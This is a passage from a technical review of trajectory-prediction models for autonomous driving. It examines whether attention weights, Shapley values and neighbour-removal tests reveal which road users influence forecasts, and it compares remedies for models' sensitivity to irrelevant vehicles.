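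Hazard and colleagues conclude that attention is a good indicator of importance, but they measured the length of the vector that each neighbour contributes, not the attention weight. This length already corrects for differences between value vectors. LaneGCN's attention also has no softmax. A correlation of 0.48 leaves most of the variance unexplained. It would normally account for 23%, but the published table lists only 13% and doesn't explain the difference.

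Baden and colleagues compared attention weights with a rule that scores how much each neighbour should matter. The rule gives a high score to a road user close to the target's path or approaching fast, and a score near zero to a parked car the target has already passed. In one scene from Argoverse 2, HPTR gave a large weight to a vehicle far behind the target and a very small one to the vehicle directly in front. Baden and colleagues say the vehicle behind had a significant impact on the forecast, but they infer this from the weights and did not test it by removing the vehicle.

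They added a layer of attention between road users to HPTR and measured how far its weights departed from the rule across the dataset. The correlation between this departure and the forecast error was 0.13, so the departure accounts for less than 2% of the variance in the error. Training the weights to follow the rule raised the correlation to 0.23. The final error fell from 1.49 to 1.46 metres, but brier-minFDE got slightly worse, from 2.28 to 2.36. Training can therefore make the weights look much more sensible while accuracy stays about the same.

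Attention can also respond to danger without showing how that danger affects the model's output. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learned to drive by trial and error in simulated Waymo scenes. Within a scene, attention on other road users tended to rise with collision risk, with an average correlation of 0.29. The paper explicitly does not address whether attention explains the agents' decisions. A fast-approaching car could raise the scores in the first attention layer whether or not later layers use that information.

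### Shapley values on prediction error

A more direct approach ignores the weights and measures how each neighbour affects the prediction error. The simplest version removes one neighbour at a time, but the result depends on which other neighbours are present. If two cars are braking ahead of the target, removing either one may change nothing, because the other provides the same information. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, accounts for this by averaging a neighbour's effect over every possible combination of the other neighbours.

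Let $v(S)$ be the model's error when it receives only the neighbours in the set $S$. With $n$ neighbours in all, the Shapley value of neighbour $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\,\text{without}\,i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

The bracket is the change in error when $i$ joins $S$. The fraction in front is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ if the neighbours enter the scene in random order. A negative value means the neighbour lowers the error on average.

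Take a target with two neighbours, A and B:

| Neighbours in the input | Error (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| A only | 0.9 |
| B only | 1.3 |
| A and B | 1.1 |

Adding A first changes the error by 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 metres, and adding it after B changes the error by 1.1 − 1.3 = −0.2 metres. The average is −0.25, so A improves the forecast. Adding B increases the error by 0.1 metres if B comes first and by 0.2 if it comes after A, so its value is +0.15 and it makes the forecast worse. The two values add up to −0.10 metres, which is the difference in error between including both neighbours and including neither. Removing one neighbour at a time from the full scene would have given −0.2 for A and +0.2 for B, which sum to zero even though the two neighbours together reduce the error by 0.10 metres.

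An attention map of the same scene might give B a weight of 0.6. That could be a fair measure of how much B moved the forecast, but it would not show that B moved it in the wrong direction.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation. A scene with 24 neighbours has almost 17 million combinations, so researchers usually sample random orders instead. The calculation also needs the recorded future trajectory to measure the prediction error, so a car cannot use it while driving.

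### Neighbours that made no difference

Makansi and colleagues were the first to apply Shapley values to trajectory prediction. They tested three published models: Social-STGCNN, which uses graph convolution; Trajectron++, which combines LSTMs with a graph of road users; and PECNet, which predicts the endpoint first and uses attention to combine information about neighbours. They also built a stronger version of Trajectron++, called Trajectron++Edge, which links each neighbour to the target separately instead of first merging all neighbours of the same type.

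The contribution of the single most helpful neighbour in each scene was averaged over all scenes. For comparison, a random road user from another scene or another time, who could not have influenced the target, was also added. On two collections of pedestrian and campus recordings (ETH-UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset) and on nuScenes, real neighbours contributed almost nothing, about the same as the random ones. Nearly all of the models' accuracy came from the target's own past.

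Removing all neighbours at once had the same result. These are the average errors of the best predicted path, whose units differ between datasets:

| Model | Dataset | With neighbours | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | ETH-UCY | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Trajectron++ | Stanford Drone | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Trajectron++Edge | nuScenes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| PECNet | Stanford Drone | 9.29 | 9.28 |
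| PECNet | Basketball | 7.95 | 9.78 |
| Trajectron++ | Basketball | 4.86 | 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge | Basketball | 4.78 | 7.49 |

The basketball data are tracks of players and the ball from professional games, where players constantly react to one another. Removing the neighbours raised the error by 23% to 57%. Real players also had much higher contribution scores than random ones. In one counter-attack, three other players and the ball contributed more to the prediction than the target's own past. The models can therefore use neighbours, but did not learn to do so from the street recordings.

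The comparison between real and random neighbours is somewhat uneven, because it takes the highest of several scores for real neighbours but not for a random one. This favours the real neighbours even if none of them matters, so the near-zero result on street data is more convincing and the gap in basketball is partly an artefact. The large rise in error without the other players shows that part of the basketball gap is real.

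Makansi and colleagues caution that a value near zero does not prove that a neighbour had no influence on the target, since the model may have failed to learn that influence. Even when a value shows that a neighbour improves the prediction, this suggests real influence only if road users affect each other with a delay and nothing outside the data affects both. The second condition fails whenever two cars respond to the same signal and the model has no information about it.

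Some statisticians also object on theoretical grounds to measuring a source's influence by leaving the source out, and argue for replacing it with a random example. Makansi and colleagues tried this on the basketball data, replacing players with others from different games, and reached the same conclusions.

Rare events have little effect on averages over ordinary driving, so the study supports only the claim that neighbours contributed little to these models' average accuracy on these datasets. Its stronger conclusion, that the models cannot reason about interactions on these datasets, would need a test on scenes where interaction is known to matter.

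### Neighbours that help and neighbours that harm

Newer models do respond to neighbouring agents. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) calculated neighbours' Shapley values on the negative log-likelihood for five such models. They trained QEANet and LAformer on nuScenes, and MTR and a similar model, EDA, on a fifth of the Waymo data. The fifth model, BeTop, was trained on all of the Waymo data and made joint forecasts. For each scene, they compared the error with all neighbours, with only those that helped according to their Shapley values, and with none.

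The last column below shows how much of the gain from the helpful neighbours disappears when the harmful ones are also present. It is the difference between the first and second errors divided by the difference between the second and third.

| Model | All neighbours (m) | Only helpful (m) | None (m) | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 | 59% |
| LAformer | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 | 46% |
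| MTR | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 | 3% |
| EDA | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 | 3% |
| BeTop (joint) | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 | 25% |

These are average distances for the best predicted path. The QEANet and LAformer results use the best of ten predicted paths, and the two datasets have different prediction horizons, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

For QEANet, the harmful neighbours cancel more than half of the benefit from the helpful ones, or two thirds when measured by log-likelihood. When Jost and colleagues added neighbours one by one, from the most helpful to the most harmful, the error fell at first and then rose. The rise was much smaller on scenes from the training set, which suggests that QEANet had learned connections between road users that held in the training scenes but not in new ones.

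Jost and colleagues describe the cancellation as a general flaw, but the distance errors of MTR and EDA hardly show it. Dropping MTR's harmful neighbours reduces its distance error by less than 1%. Its final error falls only from 1.440 to 1.436 metres, whereas removing all neighbours raises it to 1.919 metres. The effect on the log-likelihood may be larger, because Jost and colleagues used that score to sort the neighbours. They ran this test only on scenes with at most 24 road users, which leaves out the most crowded ones.

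BeTop lies between the two groups. Its final error is 2.27 metres with all neighbours, 2.07 with only the helpful ones and 2.90 with none, and its miss rates are 30%, 27% and 37% respectively. The two targets stayed in the scene in every case, so these figures measure only how the other road users affect the pair, not how the two targets affect each other, which is the main reason for predicting jointly.

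### How much of the cancellation is a fault

The "only helpful" column cannot serve as a target for a better model because, as Jost and colleagues point out, deciding which neighbours helped requires knowing the true future. Sorting neighbours in hindsight would make some appear to harm even a perfect model's predictions.

Suppose that drivers in some position brake half the time overall, but 80% of the time when the car ahead is slowing. A perfect model predicts braking with a probability of 0.5 if it has no information about that car, and 0.8 if it knows that the car is slowing. These are its negative log-likelihoods in scenes where the car ahead is slowing:

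| Input | Driver brakes (80%) | Driver changes lane (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Car ahead always included | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| Car ahead included only where it helped | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.32 |

The model's probabilities are exactly right, but in the 20% of scenes where the driver changes lane, the car ahead still counts as harmful. Removing it in only those scenes lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.32, so half of the gain appears lost to a harmful neighbour. No model could reach 0.32 without knowing in advance what the driver would do. Some of the cancellation in QEANet and BeTop must arise in the same way.

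Disagreement between training runs is better evidence of a fault. Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times with different random starting values and checked whether the networks agreed on which neighbours helped. In the example above, five perfect networks would always agree, but these agreed little more often than chance. If each network's classifications were random with even odds, all five would classify a given neighbour as helpful in about 3% of cases. Repeated forecasts from a single network were consistent, so randomness in drawing the sample paths does not explain the disagreement.

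This test uses only the sign of each value. A neighbour that barely affects the forecast can have a value just above or just below zero, and such neighbours may account for much of the disagreement. Agreement could be higher for neighbours with large effects than it is overall.

The match with human judgement was also weak. Jost and colleagues compared MTR's Shapley values with human labels of which neighbours had influenced the target. Neighbours labelled relevant were only slightly more likely than chance to help the forecast, and many harmed it. Those labelled irrelevant matched the chance pattern, though a few consistently harmed the forecast. Irrelevant neighbours that were harmful in all five MTR networks raised the negative log-likelihood by more than 4 on average, whereas relevant neighbours that were helpful in all five lowered it by only about 0.5. Adding a filter that compresses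 information about neighbours did not increase agreement among the networks.

The match can be weak even when the model relied on the right road users, because the labels record who influenced the driver, while a Shapley value measures how much a road user improved the forecast. A model may respond to the right car and still predict the wrong reaction to it, as happens in a fifth of the scenes in the braking example. But an irrelevant neighbour should have a value close to zero, so this difference does not readily explain large harmful values for such neighbours.

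Part of the rise in error in the no-neighbours column comes from giving the model unfamiliar input, as with any deletion from a trained model. Removing all neighbours raised MTR's final error by 33%, while retraining LaneRCNN's encoder and decoder without any exchange between road users raised its error by only 4%, although that test used another dataset and a shorter horizon.

The spread between training runs also suggests that scenes without neighbours are unfamiliar to the networks. Networks trained on the same data tend to behave alike on familiar scenes and diverge on unfamiliar ones, and the standard deviation of MTR's final error across its five networks was 0.04 metres with all neighbours and 0.22 metres with none. This problem affects Shapley values somewhat too, because the formula gives nearly empty scenes as much total weight as nearly full ones.

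This objection weakens the findings of Makansi and colleagues much less, because unfamiliar scenes can explain why the error rises when neighbours are removed, but not why it stays the same. On nuScenes, removing all neighbours raised QEANet's error by 6% and LAformer's by 8%, while Trajectron++ had shown no change. The newer models evidently respond to neighbours, unlike Trajectron++, but it remains uncertain how much of the 6% to 8% increase comes from losing useful information.

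### Reading an attention map

Neither Shapley study compared its values with attention weights, so they give only indirect evidence about attention maps. The clearest case is PECNet, which uses attention to combine information about neighbours but had the same error on the Stanford Drone Dataset with and without neighbours. A map of its attention weights could still highlight one pedestrian in every scene, because softmax weights always sum to one, whether or not they improve the forecast.

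In newer models, a neighbour with a large attention weight may well influence the forecast, as the results for LaneGCN suggest, but it may make the forecast less accurate. Its influence may also be specific to one trained network, just as Mercat and colleagues' attention head for the vehicle in front did not form in every training run. An attention map from a single run is therefore poor evidence about the model design or about how people drive.

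An attention map can still suggest which neighbour to test. The test is to remove or alter that neighbour, measure how far the predicted path moves, and repeat this with several separately trained networks. Altering is often better than removing, because a scene where the car ahead drives slightly faster is closer to the training data than one where it has vanished. Movement of the path and change in its accuracy need separate measurements, as LaneGCN's much lower correlation with the change in error shows.

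STA-LSTM's lane-change example, in which vehicle 2846 is the neighbour with the largest weight, could be tested in this way. If moving or removing vehicle 2846 did not change the forecast for vehicle 2858, the weight would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation of the lane change.

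## Sensitivity to neighbours that should not matter

Removing the car ahead from the input should change a forecast, but removing a parked car on the far side of a car park should not. The recorded tracks alone do not show which neighbours affected the driver. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) therefore asked people to identify these neighbours, then removed every neighbour that nobody had picked. The forecasts of every model they tested changed, in some scenes by several metres.

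### Labelling who matters

Five labellers watched each 20-second scene from Waymo's validation data. The target was always the automated vehicle, because its cameras and lidar supplied the only view of the scene. The instructions defined a causal agent as one whose presence would influence a human driver in any way, including through something it was likely to do. Labellers had to include doubtful cases, and an agent counted as causal if even one of the five marked it. Roelofs and colleagues chose these lenient rules because they wanted to be sure that the remaining road users, the non-causal agents, made no difference.

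Even so, only 13% of road users in an average scene were causal. They averaged 28 metres from the automated vehicle, compared with 49 metres for all road users. Cyclists were the most likely to be causal, followed by vehicles and then pedestrians. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that this is because cyclists usually share the road with the automated vehicle, while many cars are parked and many pedestrians stay on the pavement. All five labellers agreed on most of the causal road users, but 24% were labelled causal by only one person.

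The test removes a road user by marking its track as missing at every time step. If the labels are right, the automated vehicle would have driven the same way without the non-causal agents, so its recorded path remains the correct answer.

### Changes that cancel out

Removing all non-causal agents barely changes a model's average error, because some forecasts get worse and others get better. Roelofs and colleagues therefore ignore the direction of the change. For $n$ scenes, they calculate

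$$\text{Abs}(\Delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\text{minADE}_i^{\text{removed}}-\text{minADE}_i^{\text{full}}\right|$$

They tested three designs: Scene Transformer, Wayformer and MultiPath++, which uses LSTMs. Some versions learned to predict only the automated vehicle (AV), others all road users. The errors are for the best of six paths, averaged over horizons of three, five and eight seconds:

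| Model | Error, full scene (m) | Error, non-causal agents removed (m) | Abs(Δ) (m) | Abs(Δ) as share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++, AV only | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| Scene Transformer, AV only | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer, AV only | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |
| MultiPath++, all road users | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| Scene Transformer, all, joint | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.170 | 34.5% |
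| Scene Transformer, all, marginal | 0.305 | 0.328 | 0.081 | 26.6% |

In the first row, the average error rises by only 0.019 metres, but the error in a single scene changes by an average of 0.141 metres in either direction. The scenes that got worse therefore add 0.080 metres to the average, and the scenes that improved subtract 0.061 metres, offsetting about three quarters of the increase.

The relative changes range from 25% to 38%, but they depend on the model's original accuracy. MultiPath++ trained on all road users has the smallest relative change but the largest absolute change. Scene Transformer was more sensitive with joint prediction than with marginal prediction, perhaps because a joint model has to attend to more road users.

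In most scenes, the prediction changes by 0.1 metres or less. In some it changes by more than a metre, and in a few by as much as eight. For an automated vehicle, these rare large changes matter more than the average change.

Removing the non-causal agents improved MultiPath++'s forecast in 43% of scenes, and removing the causal agents improved it in almost as many, 42.7%. The first figure doesn't mean that the non-causal agents were harming the forecast, because the error is measured between the recorded path and the closest of six predicted paths, and even a random disturbance would reduce it in roughly half of all scenes.

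Abs(Δ) also misses some changes. If a model stops predicting a left turn when the parked cars disappear, its error stays the same as long as the driver went straight. As a check, Roelofs and colleagues drew both sets of six paths on a grid of half-metre cells and divided the number of cells that both sets crossed by the number that at least one set crossed. This measure needs no recorded future, but it ignores the speed and probability of each path. By this measure, too, forecasts changed much more when all the non-causal agents disappeared than when only a few did.

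### Removing equal numbers

Averaged over the six models, Abs(Δ) was 0.131 metres when the non-causal agents were removed and 0.145 metres when the causal ones were removed. The models may distinguish between the two groups more than these similar figures suggest, because the first test removes far more agents. A scene with 40 neighbours has about five causal agents and 35 non-causal ones.

When the number of non-causal agents removed matched the number of causal agents in the scene, Abs(Δ) fell to 0.051 metres. Removing the causal agents therefore changed the forecast almost three times as much as removing the same number of random non-causal ones. However, this comparison did not control for distance. Causal agents tend to be closer to the vehicle, and removing distant agents generally had less effect, so some of the difference may be due to distance alone.

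Wayformer, which places the target at the origin, changed its predictions little when all the removed agents were far away. Scene Transformer was more sensitive to removing distant agents. Roelofs and colleagues suspect this is because it uses a shared coordinate frame, in which distant objects have large coordinate values.

### Why the forecasts change

One explanation is overfitting. A model may have learned to associate cars in a distant car park with a certain manoeuvre because the two happened to coincide in training. Roelofs and colleagues kept training MultiPath++ long after its error on new scenes had stopped falling, and it became more sensitive to the removals. In one scene, the overtrained version predicted that the vehicle would slow down when the road ahead became emptier. Increasing the training set from 10% to 100% of the available scenes reduced sensitivity, with Abs(Δ) falling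 from 0.448 to 0.226 metres, and from 37% to 25% of the error.

Another possible explanation is that nearly empty scenes are unlike those the models were trained on. The models became more sensitive as more road users were removed, which fits this explanation. It does not rule out the first explanation, because removing more road users also removes more of the accidental patterns that a model may have learned.

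The models may also infer the shape of the road from other vehicles, even though they receive a detailed map. A row of parked cars marks the edge of the road, and waiting cross traffic marks a side street. When Roelofs and colleagues removed the non-causal agents from one scene, some of MultiPath++'s predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road. Their evidence for this explanation is a few such examples, picked from the scenes with the largest changes.

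Finally, removing road users can change which manoeuvres a model's six paths cover. The paths are not guaranteed to cover every plausible manoeuvre, and several may follow the same route at different speeds. If the driver turned right and the only path that turns right disappears, the error jumps by metres. This would explain the long tail better than a gradual loss of accuracy.

Differences in scene difficulty can inflate the measured effect of removing neighbours, as a later benchmark shows. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) held back the 15% of scenes with the most non-causal agents, trained models on ordinary scenes, and tested them on the held-back scenes with the non-causal agents removed. The final error was 21% to 27% higher than on ordinary scenes for four transformer models, including Wayformer and a smaller version of MTR. It was also 12% higher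 for a simple model that receives neither neighbours nor a map. Removing neighbours cannot affect that model, so the held-back scenes must be harder in themselves. When Roelofs and colleagues compared the same scenes before and after removal, the average final error rose by less than 9% for every model.

### Indirect influence

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) object in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* that some of the agents labelled non-causal do matter. For example, an elderly pedestrian may cause a second pedestrian to step into the target's path, so that the target has to slow down. The labels omit such indirect effects by design. In a queue of five cars, the instructions expected labellers to mark only the car directly ahead of the automated vehicle. If the first car in the queue brakes and a model uses this to predict that the automated vehicle will soon brake too, the benchmark counts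 this useful response as a fault.

Rahimi and colleagues also object to removing neighbours in groups. If two pedestrians block the target's way, removing both may clear the path even though removing either one alone changes nothing. In a simulated crowd, they found that the target often changed course when more than two individually non-causal neighbours were removed.

This second objection probably applies less to the human labels than to the simulation. A simulator applies the one-at-a-time rule exactly, but a person who watches two pedestrians block the road would most likely mark both, especially if told to include doubtful cases. Roelofs and colleagues chose human labellers partly for this reason.

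### Simulated alternatives

A real street scene cannot be replayed with one person removed, so Rahimi and colleagues simulated scenes with ORCA, a set of rules by which simulated pedestrians avoid collisions on the way to their goals. They ran each scene once with everyone present, then once more for each neighbour $i$ with that neighbour removed. The neighbour's causal effect $\mathcal{E}_i$ is the average distance between the target's simulated paths with and without that neighbour.

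Neighbours with an effect below 0.02 counted as non-causal and those above 0.1 as causal. A causal agent was direct if it came into the target's view at least once, and indirect if it never did. The model's own estimate of the effect is the distance between its forecasts with and without the neighbour. For $K$ neighbours, the average causal error is

$$\text{ACE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big|\,\lVert\hat y_{\text{full}}-\hat y_{\text{without }i}\rVert-\mathcal{E}_i\,\Big|$$

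These are the ranges for six models of recent years:

| Type of neighbour | Average causal error |
|---|---|
| Non-causal | 0.024–0.049 |
| Direct causal | 0.330–0.723 |
| Indirect causal | 0.354–0.724 |

Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the models are already fairly robust to removing single non-causal agents, and that the models' real weakness is underestimating causal effects, especially indirect ones. A plot of estimated against true effects for one model, AutoBots, supports the claim about underestimation.

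The small errors for non-causal agents are weaker evidence of robustness than they look. A model that ignored every neighbour would estimate all effects as zero, so its error for non-causal agents would be below 0.02, lower than that of any of the six models. The emphasis on indirect effects is also based on small differences. Every model had a higher error for indirect agents than for direct ones, but the difference was at most 19% and almost zero for one model.

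The simulation also differs greatly from Waymo's streets. An average scene has about 13 pedestrians, of whom eight are direct causal agents and only one is non-causal. It has no lanes or parked cars, so a model cannot mistake parked cars for the edge of the road. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Roelofs and colleagues also found small changes when they removed only a few non-causal agents. Their large changes came from removing dozens at once, which Rahimi and colleagues did not test on the models.

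### Dropping road users in training

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce this sensitivity, three of which have results on Waymo's labelled scenes. Roelofs and colleagues dropped road users at random during training. *Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) added a gate to the attention, and Jost and colleagues compressed the information about neighbours that passes through it.

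| Remedy | Model | Abs(Δ) as share of error, without and with remedy | Average error, without and with remedy (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop any neighbour | MultiPath++ | 25.1% → 22.0% | 0.900 → 0.948 |
| Drop stationary neighbours | MultiPath++ | 25.1% → 22.3% | 0.900 → 0.819 |
| Drop labelled non-causal agents | MultiPath++ | 38.0% → 37.0% | 0.395 → 0.373 |
| Gate on attention | Based on MTR | 23.6% → 15.4% | 0.385 → 0.395 |
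| Compression | MTR | 12.7% → 11.6% | 0.673 → 0.664 |
| Compression | EDA | 17.0% → 14.8% | 0.654 → 0.640 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. MTR without any remedy scores 12.7% here but 21.5% in another test by Ahmadi and colleagues, where the model was trained to predict only the automated vehicle's trajectory.

The simplest remedy, and a common one according to Wang and colleagues, is to drop road users at random during training. At each step, every neighbour has a 10% chance of being left out, while the target's recorded future stays the same. A model that relies on distant parked cars then predicts badly whenever they are missing, so it learns to rely on them less.

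Random dropping also removes causal agents. If the car ahead is removed but the target still brakes in the recording, the model learns to predict braking without a visible cause. This may be why MultiPath++ became less accurate when any neighbour could be dropped. Dropping only stationary neighbours, which are less likely to be causal, reduced both its error and its sensitivity to non-causal neighbours.

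Roelofs and colleagues then used the labels to drop only non-causal agents. They added about 30,000 labelled scenes to the training data and compared two models trained with them, one with dropping and one without. Dropping reduced the error by 6%, but the relative sensitivity by only one percentage point. This may be because the training scenes remain nearly full. In a scene with 35 non-causal agents, a 10% chance of dropping each one removes about three or four, whereas the test removes all 35. In the experiment with random dropping, though, rates of 50% and 80% worked less well.

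### A gate on attention

Ahmadi and colleagues' model, CRiTIC, first estimates which neighbours matter and then limits attention to them. A separate network compares the encoded tracks and gives each pair of road users a number $e_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of whether $j$ influences $i$. The attention step lets a neighbour's value through in proportion to this number and fills the rest with random noise:

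$$\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\left[e_{ij}\,v_j+\sigma\,(1-e_{ij})\,n_j\right]$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the ordinary attention weight, $v_j$ the rescaled value, $n_j$ the noise and $\sigma$ its strength. A training penalty keeps most links close to zero, so the network can open only a few, and it reduces forecast error most by opening those that carry useful information. The method needs no human labels. After training, the noise is switched off and a threshold turns every link fully on or off.

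The gate acts after the softmax, so blocked neighbours still take a share of the weight. If the gate blocks the cars alongside and behind in the earlier three-car example, the car ahead keeps its weight of 0.67, and the output is 0.67 × (−3), or −2 m/s. If the two blocked cars then disappear from the input, the weight on the car ahead rises to 1 and the output becomes −3 m/s. As the formula is written, even a perfect gate would leave the output somewhat sensitive to the cars it blocks.

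With only 4% of the possible links open, CRiTIC's relative change was 9.9%, compared with 21.5% for MTR. This is the paper's headline improvement of 54%. But the average error was 15% higher (0.389 metres against 0.339). With 20% of links open, the relative change was 16.0% and the error was 7% higher. The row in the table above is a fairer comparison, because it compares CRiTIC with and without the gate and the network behind it. In that comparison, the relative change falls by about a third, the average error rises by less than 3%, and mAP drops from 0.824 to 0.818.

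Ahmadi and colleagues warn against judging sensitivity alone, because a model that ignored all neighbours would be perfectly robust. They report the effect of removing non-causal agents but not of removing causal ones, so it is unclear whether CRiTIC still responds properly to the neighbours that matter.

The links only partly match the human labels. Ahmadi and colleagues measured an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.373. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one about 0.13 if 13% of neighbours are causal. The network is therefore much better than chance but still selects many neighbours that no labeller chose. Some of these may be indirect influences that the labels omit.

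They also report better results in unfamiliar places. On the INTERACTION recordings, average error rose by 0.20 metres from familiar to new locations for CRiTIC and by 0.28 metres for MTR, so CRiTIC's increase was 29% smaller. Most of that difference is due to CRiTIC's higher error on familiar locations (0.19 metres against 0.14). On new locations, its average error was 0.39 metres against MTR's 0.42, and their final errors were equal.

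### Attention guided by a rule

CRiTIC learns which neighbours matter, whereas Baden and colleagues specify it in advance with the rule described earlier, which favours road users that are close or approaching fast. They tested two ways to combine the rule's scores $\beta_{ij}$ with the learned weights $\alpha_{ij}$. The first multiplies the two and rescales the results to sum to one. The second uses a learned gate $g_{ij}$ between 0 and 1:

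$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}\,\beta_{ij}}{\sum_k\alpha_{ik}\,\beta_{ik}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad g_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}+(1-g_{ij})\,\beta_{ij}$$

Suppose a model gives 0.8 of its attention to a car far behind and 0.2 to the car ahead, while the rule gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the two sets of weights and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.31 and 0.69. A gate of one half averages the two sets, giving 0.45 and 0.55. With multiplication, a neighbour whose rule score is zero gets no weight, however useful it is. The gate avoids this, but the network could learn to set the gate to 1 and ignore the rule, so Baden and colleagues add a training penalty for departing from the rule's scores.

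When Baden and colleagues tested multiplication with an older rule designed for pedestrians, mAP fell from 0.275 to 0.237. The gate with the new rule left it almost unchanged at 0.273. They did not test forecasts with road users removed, so it is unknown whether guided attention makes forecasts less sensitive to irrelevant neighbours. The new rule considers only positions and velocities. An oncoming car beyond a central barrier can score highly because it approaches fast, and the first car in a braking queue may score low because it is far away.

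Attention to the right objects does not guarantee that they influence the output as they should. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested a driving planner in simulation by removing one object at a time. On straight single-lane roads, when one object's attention score stood out from the rest, removing that object substantially changed the plan in only 28% of cases.

### Training on simulated effects

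Rahimi and colleagues act on the encoder's output instead of the attention weights. The encoder turns the full scene into one vector and the scene without neighbour $i$ into another. Their distance $d_i$, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, should be larger for neighbours with a larger causal effect. For two neighbours with $\mathcal{E}_i<\mathcal{E}_j$, the ranking loss is

$$L=\max(0,\;d_i-d_j+m)$$

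where $m$ is a small margin. The loss is zero only if removing $j$ moves the vector further than removing $i$, by at least the margin. A simpler version uses only yes-or-no labels, and so treats a neighbour that forces the target to stop in the same way as one that makes it drift slightly sideways.

The effects come from the simulator, so the model learns to forecast real recordings and rank simulated neighbours at the same time. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. On the ETH-UCY pedestrian recordings, this lowered AutoBots' average error from 0.517 to 0.494 metres. With only a quarter of the real data, the error was 0.516 metres, about the same as the original model's error with all of it. Adding simulated scenes to the forecasting task instead gave an error of 0.507 metres with the full data but did not help with a quarter of it. Ranking was also more accurate than the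 yes-or-no version, and it lowered the error on basketball recordings by 3%, although basketball players move very differently from simulated pedestrians.

These gains are in accuracy. Rahimi and colleagues measured causal error only in the simulator, where ranking reduced it, so the results do not show whether forecasts of real traffic become less sensitive to irrelevant cars. They also expect extra supervision will not be enough for complex scenes, because noticeable causal errors remained after training.

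### Compressing information about neighbours

The filter that Jost and colleagues added to their five models is a conditional information bottleneck. It sits between the encoder and the interaction step and replaces the neighbours' vectors $N$ with a compressed version $T$. With $X$ for the target's own history and $Y$ for its future, training minimises

$$-I(Y;T\mid X)+\beta\,I(N;T\mid X)$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount one quantity reveals about another, here given the target's history. The first term favours information that improves the forecast beyond what the target's own track provides. The second penalises all information kept about the neighbours, weighted by $\beta$. A detail is therefore kept only if it improves the forecast by more than the penalty for keeping it. Unlike CRiTIC's gate, the filter does not explicitly decide which neighbours are causal.

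The filter's effect on accuracy depends on the model. It lowered the final error of both MTR and EDA by about 2%. QEANet also improved slightly, but it improved by a similar amount when no neighbours were present, so better use of neighbours cannot explain that gain. The average error rose by 4% for LAformer and 3% for BeTop. But the filter made LAformer's forecasts much steadier when Jost and colleagues added random noise to the input tracks. At the higher noise level, the change in error was 0.7% with the filter and 2.1% without it.

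The removal tests show what the filter does to each group of neighbours:

| Model | Change when causal agents are removed | Change when non-causal agents are removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 61.7% | 12.7% | 4.9 |
| MTR with filter | 58.1% | 11.6% | 5.0 |
| EDA | 72.7% | 17.0% | 4.3 |
| EDA with filter | 65.6% | 14.8% | 4.4 |

MTR and EDA respond far more to causal agents than to non-causal ones, even though a typical scene has many more non-causal agents. The six models from 2022 responded almost equally to both. The result for MTR and EDA is more favourable than the weak match between human labels and Shapley values described earlier.

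The filter hardly changes the ratio. Jost and colleagues acknowledge that the filter does not help the models distinguish causal from non-causal agents. Reducing every neighbour's influence by about a tenth, causal or not, would have had nearly the same effect.

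## Failures in interacting traffic and their effect on driving

Forecasts matter most when two road users are about to collide, but such moments are so rare in recorded traffic that they barely affect average error. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined what driving networks represent about nearby vehicles just before a collision. Information about the other vehicle became prominent in the networks only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash.

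### The seconds before a collision

The study covers three networks. A behaviour-cloning policy, a small transformer, learned to copy recorded drivers from up to 80,000 Waymo scenes. A reinforcement-learning policy learned by trial and error in simulations of up to 10,000 scenes. Some of the tests also used SMART, the step-by-step traffic model described earlier. With the most training data, the behaviour-cloning policy hit another vehicle in 7.3% of new cases and the reinforcement-learning policy in 2.3%.

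Jeon and colleagues used linear probes to find out what the networks had computed about other vehicles. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal vectors as input. Here, the probe predicted which of 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, a vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. If the probe predicts better from the internal vectors than from the raw input, the network has computed information about the future that the input does not directly contain.

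The probes scored below 0.10 out of 1 for other vehicles in the behaviour-cloning policy, but above 0.50 for the policy's own car. The low score is partly due to the scoring method, which gives rarely occupied squares the same weight as common ones. At one second, the policy's advantage over the raw input grew from 0.02 with 100 training scenes to 0.07 with 10,000, then fell to 0.06 with 80,000. At four seconds, it was never more than about 0.02. SMART kept its advantage throughout the four seconds.

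More data also helped the behaviour-cloning policy ignore distant vehicles, but among nearby vehicles it still represented those driving away as well as those coming closer.

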